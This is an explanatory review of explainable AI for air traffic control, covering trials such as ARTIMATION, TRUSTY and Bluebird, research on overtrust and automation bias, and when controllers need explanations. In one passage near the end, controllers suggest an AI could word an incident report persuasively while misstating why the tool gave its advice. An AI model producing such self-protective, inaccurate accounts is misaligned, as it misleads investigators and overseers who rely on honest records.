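The 2024 paper has no EEG workload results, so it does not contradict the later paper's finding that workload was lower with the heat map. That finding is weak, however, because Cartocci and colleagues report that the choice of display accounts for 1.6 per cent of the total variation in the workload index (an effect size of 0.016).

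That figure makes the effect look smaller than it is. About 90 per cent of the variation comes from differences between people in the same group, which have nothing to do with the display. The paper calls its effect size "partial", which should mean that it excludes those differences, but the calculation includes them. Calculated from the paper's sums of squares, the partial effect size is about 0.22. The figure for willingness has the same problem and should be about 0.19 rather than 0.072.

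The sums of squares also imply that the heat map lowered the index by about 0.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.33, so the true effect could be close to zero. Cartocci and colleagues tested four outcomes, and after a standard correction for multiple testing, neither the workload result nor the willingness result would be significant.

Neither paper says whether the EEG figures cover the traffic video, the display, the drawing or all of them, so it is unclear what the participants were doing when the index fell. Looking at a proposal for a minute is a different task from deciding what to draw. The fall in the index also contrasts with the interviews, in which most controllers expected that checking an explained proposal would take more time and could add to their workload.

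The researchers suggest that displays like the heat map could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that they had no data on speed, accuracy or errors.

### What the trial left out

The trial measured understanding only through participants' own ratings. Nobody asked them to predict what the algorithm would propose in a new situation.

Both papers also say little about the quality of the advice. Neither reports including deliberately wrong proposals, so agreement with the tool doesn't show that controllers relied on it appropriately. A controller who accepted every proposal without looking would have had a perfect agreement score. Experts agreed with the proposals less often than students did, especially with the heat map. They may have noticed weaknesses in the proposals, or just preferred their own solutions.

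The drawings could have helped to answer this. If the tool proposed a 20-degree right turn and a controller drew a 15-degree left turn, researchers could have checked both for safety to see whether controllers improved on the advice or made it worse. Neither paper reports an analysis of the drawings. Drawings made before the display appeared would have been even more useful, because they would have shown which controllers changed their minds.

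Finally, participants dealt with one conflict at a time and had no other traffic to manage, as Hurter and colleagues acknowledge. A controller actually runs a whole sector. The heat map or the storyboard could make controllers miss radio calls or overlook aircraft, and this trial would not have detected it.

According to CORDIS, ARTIMATION reduced the time needed for training, but its report gives no figures, and neither paper describes measuring training time. Participants did see potential for using the tools in training.

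The project's other test, the nine-person offline validation of its delay tool, involved a more typical case of explaining a learned model. The project trained the tool's models on real flight data from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and used LIME and SHAP to explain their predictions. CORDIS gives no results and refers readers to the validation report, which is restricted.

### Disagreement over style

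A controller can understand a proposal perfectly and still reject it, and more explanation wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement. In the ARTIMATION trial, for instance, the algorithm tended to intervene with fewer aircraft than the experts would have.

Hurter and colleagues cite two earlier findings on how much controllers differ. A 2001 study of controllers in seven countries found that they generally agreed on the factors and principles behind their solutions. It also identified 11 things controllers said they would never do, such as leaving aircraft in conflict without a fixed heading. In the MUFASA project, however, controllers were more consistent with themselves than with one another, and they agreed least on specific manoeuvres. For example, two controllers may both want to move as few aircraft as possible but choose different aircraft to turn.

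A low rating for an explained proposal is hard to interpret, because the controller may have found the explanation unclear or may have understood it and disliked the solution. Telling these apart would require a trial that varied both the explanation and how closely the proposal matched the controller's own style. The European project MAHALO set out to study this combination. In the ARTIMATION interviews, some controllers asked for a tool that would learn how they worked. Such a tool would probably receive better ratings, but it might also repeat its user's mistakes.

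In another European project, TAPAS, controllers from Spain's air navigation provider tested explanations at different levels of automation in real-time simulations in Madrid. Trainers and industry representatives also took part, according to CORDIS. A project member compared the need for explanation to chess, where some moves need no explanation and others need a lot of comment. He added that beyond a certain point, exhaustive explanations become too complex to be useful. This matches what the ARTIMATION experts said, although CORDIS gives no measurements to support it.

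### Thinking aloud about Hawk and Falcon

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from sessions in which controllers judged two automated agents while watching them control simulated traffic. The sessions were part of Bluebird, a British project run by the air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The controllers said what they were thinking as they watched, so the researchers could hear how they interpreted the displays.

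Hawk, one of the two agents, follows rules and doesn't plan beyond its next instruction to an aircraft. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to plan routes for several aircraft together. After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose to display the agent's plan and the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limit what the agent can do with a selected aircraft. Circles marked the relevant aircraft, and lines showed Falcon's planned routes. A list in the corner showed recent instructions from either agent, which controllers could use to try to infer what Hawk was doing.

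Marking the relevant aircraft helped controllers find faults in Hawk's reasoning. In one case, they could see why Hawk was too cautious. It had treated an aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the gap shrinks by one nautical mile every five minutes, so aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum.

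This comes closer to testing understanding than a rating from 1 to 5 does, because the controllers made a specific claim about how the agent worked, which could easily be checked against Hawk's rules. The researchers don't report checking the controllers' diagnoses systematically, so we don't know what share were correct.

At another point, the controllers couldn't understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They could see that a competent controller would have let it do so, but the display didn't show the reason for the delay.

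Falcon showed more but was harder to follow. It starts with the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the aircraft in the way. It then finds the aircraft that affect those, and so on, and plans for the whole group. If aircraft B limits the route of aircraft A, and aircraft C limits B but is nowhere near A, Falcon still counts C as relevant to A, and a controller looking at A may wonder why. One controller said that Hawk showed immediately what was relevant, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret".

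Controllers did not necessarily trust the agents after seeing their reasoning. They often judged that the agents fell short of good professional practice, and they thought less of an agent when it repeated a mistake. One controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity" towards an agent that kept failing to act early on a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may understand an agent and consider it safe, but still not trust it because its control does not meet their standards. A display meant to support appropriate reliance succeeds if controllers trust a weak agent less.

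These findings are preliminary. The paper doesn't report how many controllers took part, and it describes no comparison in which controllers saw the same agents without the extra information. They might have noticed Hawk's excessive caution from its instructions alone. They were also observing without responsibility for the traffic, so they could give the agent their full attention. The sessions show what experienced controllers look for in an agent's behaviour, but not whether they would catch its mistakes while working.

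### TRUSTY's remote tower

ARTIMATION's successor, TRUSTY, tested explanations in a setting where controllers had other work to do. Its tool, APSARA, uses machine-learning models to detect aircraft, vehicles and hazards in camera images of an airfield, transcribe radio speech, and search the transcripts for signs of danger. According to CORDIS, it combines these results into alerts for the controller. CORDIS's *Trustworthy AI gives remote digital towers a boost* adds that the project uses interactive dashboards to show real-time data, and storytelling to describe the factors behind a prediction.

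ENAC reports that 17 expert controllers took part in the final validation during the first two weeks of March 2025. They used radio to manage simulated traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac airport, including pushback, taxiing and take-off. At the same time, they supervised a small aerodrome at Muret-Lherm, where they had no radio contact with pilots and the tool detected events from video and sound.

This arrangement fixes a main weakness of the ARTIMATION trial. A controller reading an explanation about Muret has less attention for Toulouse, so a trial could measure whether the explanation delays radio calls or causes the controller to miss something. But ENAC says the purpose was to understand how people interact with AI, not to measure controllers' performance. The tool could also have made realistic mistakes, such as reporting a shadow as a vehicle, but ENAC does not say whether the scenarios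 included any.

ENAC promised to share the main findings soon. CORDIS now lists a validation report, a final project report and a 2026 conference paper by Kebir and colleagues among TRUSTY's results. Deep Blue's *Situational Awareness Data* (2026), a small spreadsheet from the project, has been public since April 2026. The CORDIS summary contains no figures from the trial and describes the tool's technical readiness as low. According to the summary, real-time adaptation to the controller's trust is expected in later phases of research.

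SESAR JU's *TRUSTY* includes immersive analytics in the project's plans, but neither ENAC's account of the validation nor the CORDIS summary mentions a headset or other immersive display. Like ARTIMATION, TRUSTY can't be counted as evidence that immersive explanations help controllers unless its detailed reports describe a test of such explanations.

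## Overtrust in explained advice

Neither ARTIMATION nor TRUSTY has reported giving controllers deliberately wrong advice. Most of the evidence on whether explanations help people reject bad advice comes from medicine and online experiments, with a little from spaceflight.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) follows earlier research in distinguishing trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. A controller may distrust a tool and still accept the turn it recommends because there is no time to work out another. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and so following its advice when it is wrong.

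Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. An air traffic controller who accepts a recommended turn despite seeing a third aircraft in the way makes an error of commission, while a driver who misses a pedestrian because the windscreen display drew no box makes an error of omission.

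Higher trust is good only if the system deserves it. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person worked once with explanations and once without. Participants performed better and trusted the agent more when they had explanations, but the agent's accuracy had no significant effect on their trust. The study could have missed an effect because it had only about ten people at each level of accuracy. Even so, if a supplier had reported only the rise in trust, a buyer could not have judged from it whether the agent was any good.

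Trust ratings also do not reliably predict behaviour. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a connection, but people's stated reliance accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

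Air traffic controllers already work safely with tools they do not fully trust. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a UK study, found that they learn from daily use and from colleagues where each tool is dependable and where it isn't. A new explanation should help them make this distinction. Raising their trust in a tool overall would make the distinction harder to see.

### The two rates that matter

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have people answer a question alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. The informative cases are those in which the person and the advice disagree and one of them is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the two usual measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023. In words, they are

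$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person corrects the answer}}{\text{cases where the person is wrong at first and the advice is right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person is right at first and the advice is wrong}}$$

The share of cases in which wrong advice misleads someone who was right is 1 − RSR.

Suppose a supplier tests two displays for the tool that proposes turns. With each display, the controller was wrong and the tool right in 20 cases, and the controller was right and the tool wrong in 10.

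| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 10) | 3 | 8 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 9 | 10 |
| Net gain if each error caused by wrong advice counts five times | −3 | −22 |

Display B ranks first if a trial counts only correct decisions. But the errors that the tool corrects may be mostly inefficient turns, while the ones it causes bring aircraft too close together. An assessor might therefore count each error the tool causes five times. Display B no longer ranks first once that factor exceeds 1.2, and at a factor of five both displays are worse than having no tool.

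The tool's reliability also matters. If a better tool produced only 2 cases of the second kind for every 20 of the first, and the rates stayed the same, B would win again, by 10 to 9, even at a factor of five. But the rates might change, because people who almost never see an error probably look less carefully for one.

The difference between how often controllers follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice shows how well they tell the two apart. With display A, they follow right advice in 60 per cent of cases and wrong advice in 30 per cent, a gap of 30 points. With display B, the rates are 90 and 80 per cent, a gap of 10 points. An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow advice will tend to raise both rates.

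Under one definition listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), reliance is excessive when wrong advice misleads people more often than right advice corrects them. Display B would pass that test, so the test is too lenient for a control room. None of these measures covers errors of omission, which a trial can detect only if it includes cases where the tool fails to flag a real conflict.

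### Experiments with wrong advice

In 2023 the medical journal *JAMA* published an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. After two cases without help, each clinician saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

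One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps pointed to irrelevant features such as low bone density, so the evidence of the fault was on the screen. Clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help, and their accuracy changed as follows:

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
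|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

For the biased models, heatmaps improved the result by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have prevented more than half of the damage or none of it. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A patch of colour over a bone does not show them that the model has confused age with pneumonia. The two rates can't be calculated from this study because clinicians did not first answer the same cases alone.

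Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

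In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA had given a wrong answer in 17 of those 23 cases.

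Another experiment, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), tested non-experts on an art task and professionals on a dermatology task. Misleading advice lowered accuracy from 51.2 to 34.0 per cent in the first and from 51.0 to 43.9 per cent in the second. The table compares the two rates in both experiments:

| | Right advice corrected the person | Wrong advice misled the person |
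|---|---|---|
| CORA, all cases | 64.3% | 35.4% |
| CORA, at least one source judged supportive | 76.9% | 65.2% |
| CORA, no source judged supportive | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| Art task | 30.6% | 33.4% |
| Dermatology task | 10.0% | 14.9% |

The two middle rows for CORA resemble displays B and A. When physicians thought a source supported CORA's answer, they were much more likely to follow it, right or wrong, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers shrank from 26 points to 12. The row for misleading answers with apparent support covers only 23 cases, and physicians got 15 of them wrong in the end. The study also did not assign citations at random, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been readier to see support in the source, although they were told to judge the two separately.

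In the art task, people who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worst when it was right. Participants seem to have differed more in their general willingness to follow the AI than in their ability to spot its mistakes.

Some explanations make people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that show similar examples, which for a controller might be past conflicts with the same geometry. People corrected more of their own errors with examples than with explanations based on the model's inputs, but they kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation. In one group in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to right advice 76.7 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 73.3 per cent of the time, so the explanations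 hardly helped them tell the two apart.

Written explanations did slightly better in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested advice drawn from several kinds of data. They raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 when it gave a separate recommendation for each kind of data. People overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7 per cent) and without (40.0 per cent), but they overrode it less often when the recommendations were separate.

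None of these experiments had participants drive or control traffic. The spacecraft study is the closest to process control, but its published summary reports only overall performance, so it doesn't show whether explanations helped people reject the agent's wrong diagnoses.

### Joint performance of people and AI

Most meta-analyses measure how well a person and an AI perform together. The best known, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), examined 106 experiments with 370 separate results. MIT Sloan, where Malone works, reports that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, but were more likely to succeed on tasks in which people outperformed the AI. Big Medium's blog post about the paper, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, adds that neither explanations nor confidence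 scores significantly affected joint performance.

Results on explanations from other studies agree fairly well. Haag found that adding explanations gave only a small gain over advice alone, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a typical result from 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not significant.

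In the CORA experiment, physicians did better with CORA's help but still worse than CORA alone. The published counts imply that physicians using CORA were right in 82.6 per cent of cases and CORA alone in 87.5 per cent. The physicians would have reached 94 per cent if they had accepted every right correction and rejected every wrong one.

That comparison counts all errors equally. If every error caused by wrong advice counts five times, always following CORA would have scored 171 − (5 × 48) = −69 relative to the physicians' own answers. The physicians' actual use of the advice scored 110 − (5 × 17) = 25, leaving aside the six right answers they lost for other reasons. A finding that people make an AI's results worse can therefore reverse when the AI's errors are more dangerous than the people's.

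Positive results also need scrutiny, because overtrust can look like an improvement in a trial. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In that situation, anything that makes people follow the AI more often raises the team's score, even an uninformative explanation.

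### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may assume that a system that can explain its advice is competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 participants on whether explanations can increase harmful advice-taking, examining this "competence-based trust" and people's sense of responsibility. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more tended to rely on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. These are correlations, and may arise because people who already trusted the AI were more willing to read its explanations.

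A study with the social-innovation programme MIT Solve compared AI advice given with and without reasons. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions about competition entries. Adding a narrative explanation made evaluators more likely to follow the advice and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong, and did not improve their decisions.

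One remedy is to make operators decide before they see the advice, so that the system's reasons do not shape their first view of the problem. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports the effect in its title from a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. The protection is limited, though. The physicians in the CORA experiment also answered first, and CORA's advice still led them to abandon 17 of 48 right answers.

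Deciding first is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. *Does More Advice Help?* notes that such measures can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the example with two displays, a measure that turned B's results into A's would prevent five errors caused by wrong advice but leave six other errors uncorrected.

The measure also takes time, and in the earlier example of converging aircraft, a 30-second delay reduces separation by about a mile. It may add little for experienced controllers, since the experts in the ARTIMATION trial already compared the advice with their own solution. It would matter more for students, who were more inclined to doubt themselves.

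An alternative is to support operators while they are still gathering information. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested this continuous support with pilots and found it helped them think beyond the limits of the system. They also decided faster when they had both the support and recommendations. This makes continuous support more attractive than cognitive forcing when time is short, but whether it prevents overtrust depends on what pilots do when the recommendation is wrong.

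### Persuasive pictures and stated uncertainty

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research that found misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text. Wrong text that matches a wrong picture can compound the error, whereas people are more likely to question the AI if the two conflict. A bad explanation may therefore be hardest to reject when it is a polished storyboard whose captions match its images. Such a storyboard would look the same whether the tool was nearly certain or guessing.

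Showing the tool's uncertainty is meant to correct overtrust. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI's advice. Displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Questions that prompted people to examine the AI's reasoning also significantly improved how well their reliance matched the advice's correctness. But a chart of the AI's past performance seemed to make people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong.

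*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the spacecraft study, compared likelihoods in words with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. People performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the numbers and justifications helped most in those cases. The experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the justifications. However, the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall effect of confidence scores.

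Part of the difficulty is that operators need to know how likely a tool is to be right when they disagree with it, and a confidence score does not measure this. Suppose a controller and a tool are each right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The tool is right and the controller wrong in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of cases, and the reverse is true in another 9 per cent. When they disagree, the tool is therefore right only half the time, even though its stated confidence of 90 per cent is accurate overall.

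If an error caused by wrong advice counts five times as much as any other error, following the tool when it and the operator disagree is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds five sixths, or about 83 per cent. CORA was right in 171 (78 per cent) of the 219 cases in which only one of CORA and the physician was right. A useful display could show this percentage for similar disagreements, although collecting the data would require controllers to record their own solutions before seeing the tool's.

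Stating a model's uncertainty has its own drawbacks. It gives operators more to read, and a low confidence score can make them reject correct advice. The score is also useless if it is wrong, as it often is for unfamiliar images.

### The cost of checking advice

Accepting advice may be reasonable when checking it takes a lot of effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. Explanations can add to that effort. Kucher, Zohrevandi and Westin (2025) point out in *Towards Visual Analytics for Explainable AI in Industrial Applications* that more transparency often means more information to manage. Research cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* links more elaborate explanations to stronger over-reliance.

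If a tool makes one bad proposal in 50 and a thorough check takes 20 seconds, a controller needs nearly 17 minutes of checking to find each error. If the check took 2 seconds, that would fall to 100 seconds. After 49 good proposals in a row, the next check will seem like a waste of time. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that over-reliance grew as people used an AI repeatedly, so a one-hour trial may underestimate it.

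Overtrust is a reason to favor explanations that operators can easily verify. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes cost-benefit research that found situations in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. A solution-space display fits this approach, but a bar chart of attributions does not, because operators can't check the length of a bar against the traffic.

Verification also has to test whether the advice is correct. CORA's citations were fairly quick to check, but checking them could show only that a source seemed to support the answer. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, checking made the physicians worse off. A solution-space display lets controllers test the proposed turn itself, as long as the display's data are correct. A trial to measure how much this protects controllers would have to include unsafe proposals and give half of the participants the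 same advice without the display.

Easy verification takes the least time of the three remedies, but many decisions don't allow it. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* notes that when users are very unsure of the answer, a finished recommendation does little to improve their understanding, and they have little choice but to rely on it. The clinicians in the *JAMA* study had no quick calculation to settle whether a patient had pneumonia.

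### Rejecting good advice

Some people rely on AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. The professionals in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* accepted a needed correction only one time in ten. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts its own results with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on themselves. A few visible errors can also make people rely on AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust collapsed after an error even though the system was performing as well as expected.

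Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also overlooked that both judgements often came from the same information, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between independent opinions. Giving the AI more weight in every case would not correct this second error.

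Explanations can cause harm even when the advice is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, wrong explanations of correct advice made people and AI perform worse together. People also picked up the flawed reasoning and were worse at the task afterwards. A faithful explanation could also lead an operator to reject good advice. For example, if a tool correctly proposes a right turn but its chart shows the aircraft's type as the main reason, a sensible controller may refuse the turn.

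Refusing advice may be the better habit if the tool's errors are dangerous enough. Suppose a third display, C, makes controllers so wary that they follow right advice in only 6 of the 20 cases and wrong advice in 1 of the 10. At a factor of five, C scores +1, which is better than A or B, while ignoring the tool entirely would score zero. But C leaves 14 of the controllers' own errors uncorrected. To reduce that number safely, the controllers need a better way to recognise which advice is right, or a tool that is wrong less often. Showing them fewer reasons or more persuasive ones would not do this.

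An explanation can also make an operator doubt a sound solution, even if the operator keeps it in the end. Suppose a controller has already chosen a safe left turn when the tool proposes a right turn and gives three plausible reasons. The controller reads them, hesitates for 30 seconds, and then orders the left turn. This counts as a success under RSR, even though the aircraft have moved closer together during the delay. Trials should therefore record when operators act as well as what they decide.

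## When to explain, how much and to whom

Aircraft keep moving while a controller reads an explanation during a conflict. Hurter and colleagues concluded from ARTIMATION that explanations matter more before and after live control than during it. Cocchioni and colleagues, who drew guidelines from ARTIMATION and MAHALO, likewise recommend transparency for tasks and phases without time pressure, such as planning. On this view, controllers should learn in training how a tool works and go over its odd proposals in a debriefing.

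The opposing view is that live advice must be explainable when the tool gives it. A controller who accepts a suggested turn is immediately responsible for it, and a debriefing can't undo a bad one. In *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) expect explanations to become critical for decisions during operations in fields such as aviation.

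Nobody disputes that explanations are useful in training, but there is disagreement about whether to show them in the minute when the controller has to decide. The answer depends on the traffic conflict.

### Three conflicts

With only two aircraft, as in the earlier example, there is little to explain because the controller can see both tracks and knows why one aircraft has to turn. The display can add that a 20-degree right turn leaves 9.8 miles between them, which takes a second or two to read. Longer explanations can wait for the debriefing.

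In a busy sector, the controller has more to check and less time to check it. Suppose there are 12 aircraft and the tool proposes turning two of them. The new tracks affect 21 pairs of aircraft: the two that turn, plus each of those two paired with each of the other ten. At two seconds a pair, a full check takes 42 seconds. The controller can't also read a storyboard, but can read one line giving the smallest new separation and the aircraft involved. That line has to appear during the conflict, because without it the controller can only trust the tool or ignore the tool.

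Live explanation is most useful when the tool proposes something the controller did not expect. Suppose the controller intends to turn an aircraft 15 degrees left and the tool proposes 30 degrees right. If the tool has accounted for a newly closed area to the left, the controller needs to know before giving the instruction, and a short message such as "15 left enters closed area in 3 minutes" is enough. If the tool cannot give a reason the controller can check, the controller can go ahead with the left turn.

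To give that answer, the tool must identify which alternative the controller has in mind. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that the system could detect the disagreement or the controller could ask. Asking is simpler. The controller points at a heading, and the tool shows what is wrong with it. The route planner by Zou and colleagues works in milliseconds, so computing time need not be an obstacle.

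Another option is to make unexpected proposals rarer. Cocchioni and colleagues report that in MAHALO's experiments with 36 controllers, the controllers responded better to advice that matched their own preferred separation distance. More transparency had no overall effect, although its effect varied with how well the advice matched. The researchers suggest that personalised tools may need less transparency. But a tool that always proposes what the controller would have done can't warn about a closed area the controller has missed.

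Explanations of how a tool works should be given outside live control, as the ARTIMATION researchers recommend, but controllers should still have the facts they need to check a proposal during live control.

### What eight controllers wanted explained

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) questioned eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) from four countries. They were 31 to 48 years old and had 7.8 years' experience on average, and three were instructors. Each controller had an online session of 2 to 3.5 hours, which began with an interview about AI and about explanations in their own training.

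The researchers then described a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict and proposes a new heading for one aircraft and a new altitude for another. They went through 11 situations, in a different random order for each controller, and asked whether the controller would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation |
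|---|---|
| Writing a report on the decision | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Two similar conflicts received different advice | 6 of 8 |
| Learning new strategies from the tool | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | Half |
| Doubting a new and unfamiliar tool | 1 of 8, and 2 on request |
| Agreeing with the advice | None, and 1 on request |

Controllers also strongly wanted reasons when they worried that advice was unsafe or that the tool favoured certain aircraft. For example, if the tool dealt with the higher of two equally urgent aircraft first, they wanted to know whether the order was based on speed or some other objective factor.

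More participants wanted explanations for paperwork than for anything else. But when they ranked the 11 situations by importance, they put safety first and reports and talking to supervisors last, although the differences were not statistically significant. The number of people who want an explanation is therefore a poor guide to where it would prevent an accident.

Two controllers noted that an AI could word a report in a way that protects them. Such a report might be persuasive but misstate why the tool gave its advice. A record of the inputs, the software version and the proposal as it appeared on the screen would be more useful to an investigator.

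The controllers disagreed about whether they needed an explanation for advice they had rejected. One said it was usually unnecessary, while another said it could completely change the decision. Both views make sense, because a controller who already has a safe solution loses little by ignoring the tool, unless the tool is using information the controller doesn't have.

The results of Fennedy and colleagues give little support to their claim that explanations can build trust. Five of the eight participants considered an explanation unnecessary when they doubted the tool, and one said that distrust would make them sceptical of any explanation. Seeing the tool perform well over several months may persuade such people more than explanations would.

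The study records what controllers expect to need, but none of them used a tool, saw a display or worked under time pressure. People often misjudge what will help them, as the differences between perceived and tested understanding show, so these answers are more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding what to build.

### Selective explanation in CODA

In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed requirements for a digital assistant called CODA in three workshops at ENAC between November 2023 and October 2024. Thirteen people took part besides the research team: eight controller instructors with more than 15 years' experience each, three student controllers and two engineering students.

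CODA takes over routine tasks, such as preparing a handover to the next sector, and leaves conflicts to the controller. In Manual mode it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light mode it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong mode it takes the task, notifies the controller and allows a few seconds for a veto.

The controllers complained that they couldn't see what CODA was doing, but they didn't ask for longer or more frequent explanations. They wanted a brief notice when a task changed hands. The researchers decided that it should cover five points:

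- what has changed
- which flight or task it concerns
- why CODA is acting now
- what will happen if the controller does nothing
- what the controller can do about it

A typical reason would be that CODA predicts heavy traffic and a high task load. The controller can open a separate panel for further detail.

Only the third point is an explanation in the usual sense. The last two help the controller stay in charge of the work and would be useful even if CODA followed the simplest rules.

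The first design allowed five seconds for a veto. Controllers called this much too short and suggested 10 or 15. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had started on it. The veto period limits how long an explanation can be, because controllers need to read it before their chance to veto ends.

These are requirements for a prototype. The paper reports no measurements of speed, workload or understanding, and only two controllers reviewed the final design. Because CODA handles only non-critical tasks, the workshops also can't show how much explanation a controller needs for advice on a conflict.

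### Explanations on request

The simplest way to limit explanations is to wait until someone asks. One participant in the study by Fennedy and colleagues suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar screen. Another wanted to click on a proposal and see the result of accepting it.

Controllers can ignore an explanation button when they don't need it. But people press it only when something seems odd, and dangerous advice may look normal. In the earlier three-aircraft example, a 20-degree right turn resolves the visible conflict but brings the aircraft within a mile of a third one. A controller who considers the turn obvious has no reason to press the button. Safety information should therefore appear automatically, and the button should show the rest of the explanation.

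### Layers of detail

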